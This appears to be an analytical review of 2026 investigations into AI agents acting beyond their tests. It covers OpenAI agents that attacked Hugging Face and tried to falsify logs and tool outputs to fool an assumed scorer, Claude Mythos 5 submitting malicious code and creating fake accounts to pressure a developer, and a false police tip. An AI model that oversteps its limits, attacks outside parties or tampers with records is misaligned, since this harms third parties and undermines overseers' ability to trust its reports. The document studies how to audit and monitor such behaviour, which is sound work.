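OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for their writers in the transcripts. They found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI found six of the 15 with a more detailed search, and its own larger check put the share at roughly 30%. The transcripts therefore lacked most of the attack, and conclusions about "the agents" could have reflected how OpenAI chose the transcripts.

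For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators traced another 100 random messages. They matched 93 to the exact action that wrote each one, and six more to the agent probably responsible. They conclude that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board. "Well over 95%" is slightly overstated, because a sample of 100 can't rule out a share as low as about 95%.

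The same completeness test used for the emails under P-7 exposed a serious gap here and led OpenAI to fill most of it. But both records came from OpenAI, and the message board was a by-product of a shared software store that nobody had designed as a log. OpenAI had replaced that store on 6 July to fix a security flaw, which erased an earlier message board. The investigators therefore had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps from the days before.

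| Evidence | What the investigators checked | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board | Agents' attempts to edit or delete messages, none of which seemed to succeed | OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system holding it |
| Transcripts | Whether random messages from the board had a matching action | Most lack a small part of the agent's activity, and OpenAI's word is the main evidence that it removed nothing |
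| Times of individual actions | Estimates from times that appeared in tool results, with 20 exact times from OpenAI as a check | Half the test estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off |

OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the exact time of every action with the time and computing power available. The missing times make it harder to tell what an agent had read before it acted.

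### False entries in the transcripts

The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so many of them tried to change the evidence. Some edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI's software wrote by a separate mechanism. This is good evidence for keeping the main record out of an agent's reach.

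Agents also found ways to make a tool call return false output, which then went into the real transcript. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such output. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out better-disguised ones.

Wijk and colleagues mention no hash chain, signature or outside checkpoint protecting OpenAI's records. The only signatures they describe are the agents' own. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys, and they signed 429 messages. The investigators also used Hugging Face's account of the attack, an outside record, for some technical details. Their transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents on 13 July.

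The LessWrong post *The agents used better integrity primitives* argues that software outside the agents' control should have signed each tool call and linked the records in a hash chain. The findings support signing by outside software more strongly than they support the hash chain. The false outputs were already false when they were recorded, so a chain would have preserved them, as it did the false records in Dai and colleagues' tests. A recorder that the agents couldn't interfere with might have prevented the false outputs, even without a chain.

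A chain with an early checkpoint held outside OpenAI could have let the investigators test the company's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. But they noticed no redaction and found no case of an agent changing a transcript entry after the software had written it, so the incident doesn't show that sealed logs would have changed any finding.

The post also disputes OpenAI's statement that none of the observed tampering affected the logs that graders or monitors see. False outputs reached the transcripts that METR received. Wijk and colleagues don't establish whether graders or monitors read the same transcripts, so the disagreement is unresolved.

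### AI reviewers and the agents' motives

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on Sol.

The reviewing model, Sol, overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. An early search for deception also missed the false tool outputs in the transcripts. The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. A reviewing model from another company would have been a useful check.

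OpenAI had much of this evidence on its own systems during the attack. But it didn't know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had an earlier warning on 4 July, when traffic from agents overloaded a system and caused an outage. The agents had been leaving each other messages since at least 26 June, but OpenAI began a security investigation only after the outage.

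The investigators had a model label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. The model labeled 97 agents as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

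Wijk and colleagues conclude only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked. They are right to be cautious, because they hadn't checked the labels carefully, they found the two main motives hard to separate, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Some other evidence supports their explanation, since many agents already believed their tasks were impossible and so had little use for a solution. The investigators couldn't test the explanation on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it.

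Compliance was easy to judge because the tasks permitted only one specified method of attack on one target, and agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope. Integrity took much more work, especially checking whether the records were complete. Reasonableness needed little review because the agents clearly should not have attacked an outside company.

### Replaying a test with one fact changed

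The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in its hacking tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. The tests had live internet access, which was AISI's normal practice at the time. Investigators could still run the model after the incident.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July, before anyone had read the transcripts, and stopped the runs within an hour. Automated scans and human experts then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

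In the worst incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The transcripts show what the model did, but not whether it knew it was dealing with real people. AISI called this uncertain in its August technical report, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. In one passage of reasoning, reproduced in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real. It still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

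To test whether a mistaken belief had caused the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the scenario as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 and other models in it. The simulation let each model make new decisions, which a deterministic replay would not have done. In one version, the researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the explanation were right, this correction should have made attacks rarer, but according to AISI it didn't. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

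The replay is stronger evidence than the original reasoning alone because it tests the excuse. One limitation is that the target in the simulation wasn't real, so a model that doubted the researchers' statement would have been right. The direct questions partly address this objection, but a model's answers may not match what guided its actions. The replay makes a simple misunderstanding an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish what the model believed in July.

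Anthropic had used a similar method on a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. In the original transcript, the model's reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet and considered its actions consistent with knowing this.

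AISI also tried newer Claude models, which attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A lower attack rate is compatible with both explanations, so researchers would need a test that the models couldn't recognize to tell them apart.

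The hard question in this case was whether Mythos 5 had reasonable grounds for concluding that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications were often invalid. A reviewer can judge this by comparing the conclusion with the evidence the model had, without knowing whether the model sincerely believed it. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. That seems right, because otherwise an agent could excuse almost anything by writing that the situation wasn't real.

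The study's abstract doesn't mention sealed logs, an outside record, or any doubt that the transcripts were genuine. AISI was investigating its own test with its own records. Anthropic, the model's developer, carried out a parallel review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It examined the nine Mythos 5 runs, out of 43, that contained unsanctioned actions and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A second reviewer can catch a mistaken interpretation but can't detect a missing transcript if both reviewers start from the same set.

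### A false tip that went unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The case was one of several in Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

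Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after it was sent. If so, the company took at least 62 days to notice the tip and at most 19 more to tell the police. Fortune reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

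The police website received the tip, so an outside record existed from the first day. The site marked the tip as spam, which probably limited the harm but also gave detectives little reason to investigate its source. Anthropic ran the model that sent the tip, but for more than two months neither the company nor the police knew there was anything to compare.

The case of the false murder tip provides no evidence that sealed logs would have helped. Anthropic and the police both date the tip to 18 July, so they don't disagree about the basic record, and sealing a log can't alert anyone to a false tip.

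None of the three reviews looks especially hard here. The only complication is the task, because a model that has to carry out example tasks on random webpages may well submit a form. Sending false information about a murder was still unreasonable, but much of the fault lies with whoever allowed the task to run on live websites. The main failure was that nobody reviewed the action soon after it happened.

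### Choosing which records to read

Records are read late partly because there are so many of them, but a search can also miss an incident because it leaves out the relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It missed a fourth, from January, because Anthropic had wrongly left out the set of transcripts that contained it. Staff found the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

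The record of the January incident had therefore existed for about seven months. The list of transcripts to search was incomplete, and checking the hashes of the listed transcripts wouldn't have revealed this. An auditor would need a separate source, such as network logs showing which tests had contacted outside addresses. The planned outside review also helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to assemble the evidence again for it.

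Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result, published on 9 September, is consistent with the later discovery of the police tip, since Anthropic may consider a false tip less serious than breaking into another organization's systems. But reporting only the most serious cases from a search can leave less serious ones unexamined, and the people they affected would also want to know about them.

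A company could shorten the delay by sorting actions as they happen. Ordinary software can easily recognize when an agent submits a form to an outside website, so a rule could send every such action to a reviewer the same day or hold it until someone approves it. AISI's alert about data transfers lends this some support, because it exposed the activity within about three days of its start. Anthropic took a simpler step and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.
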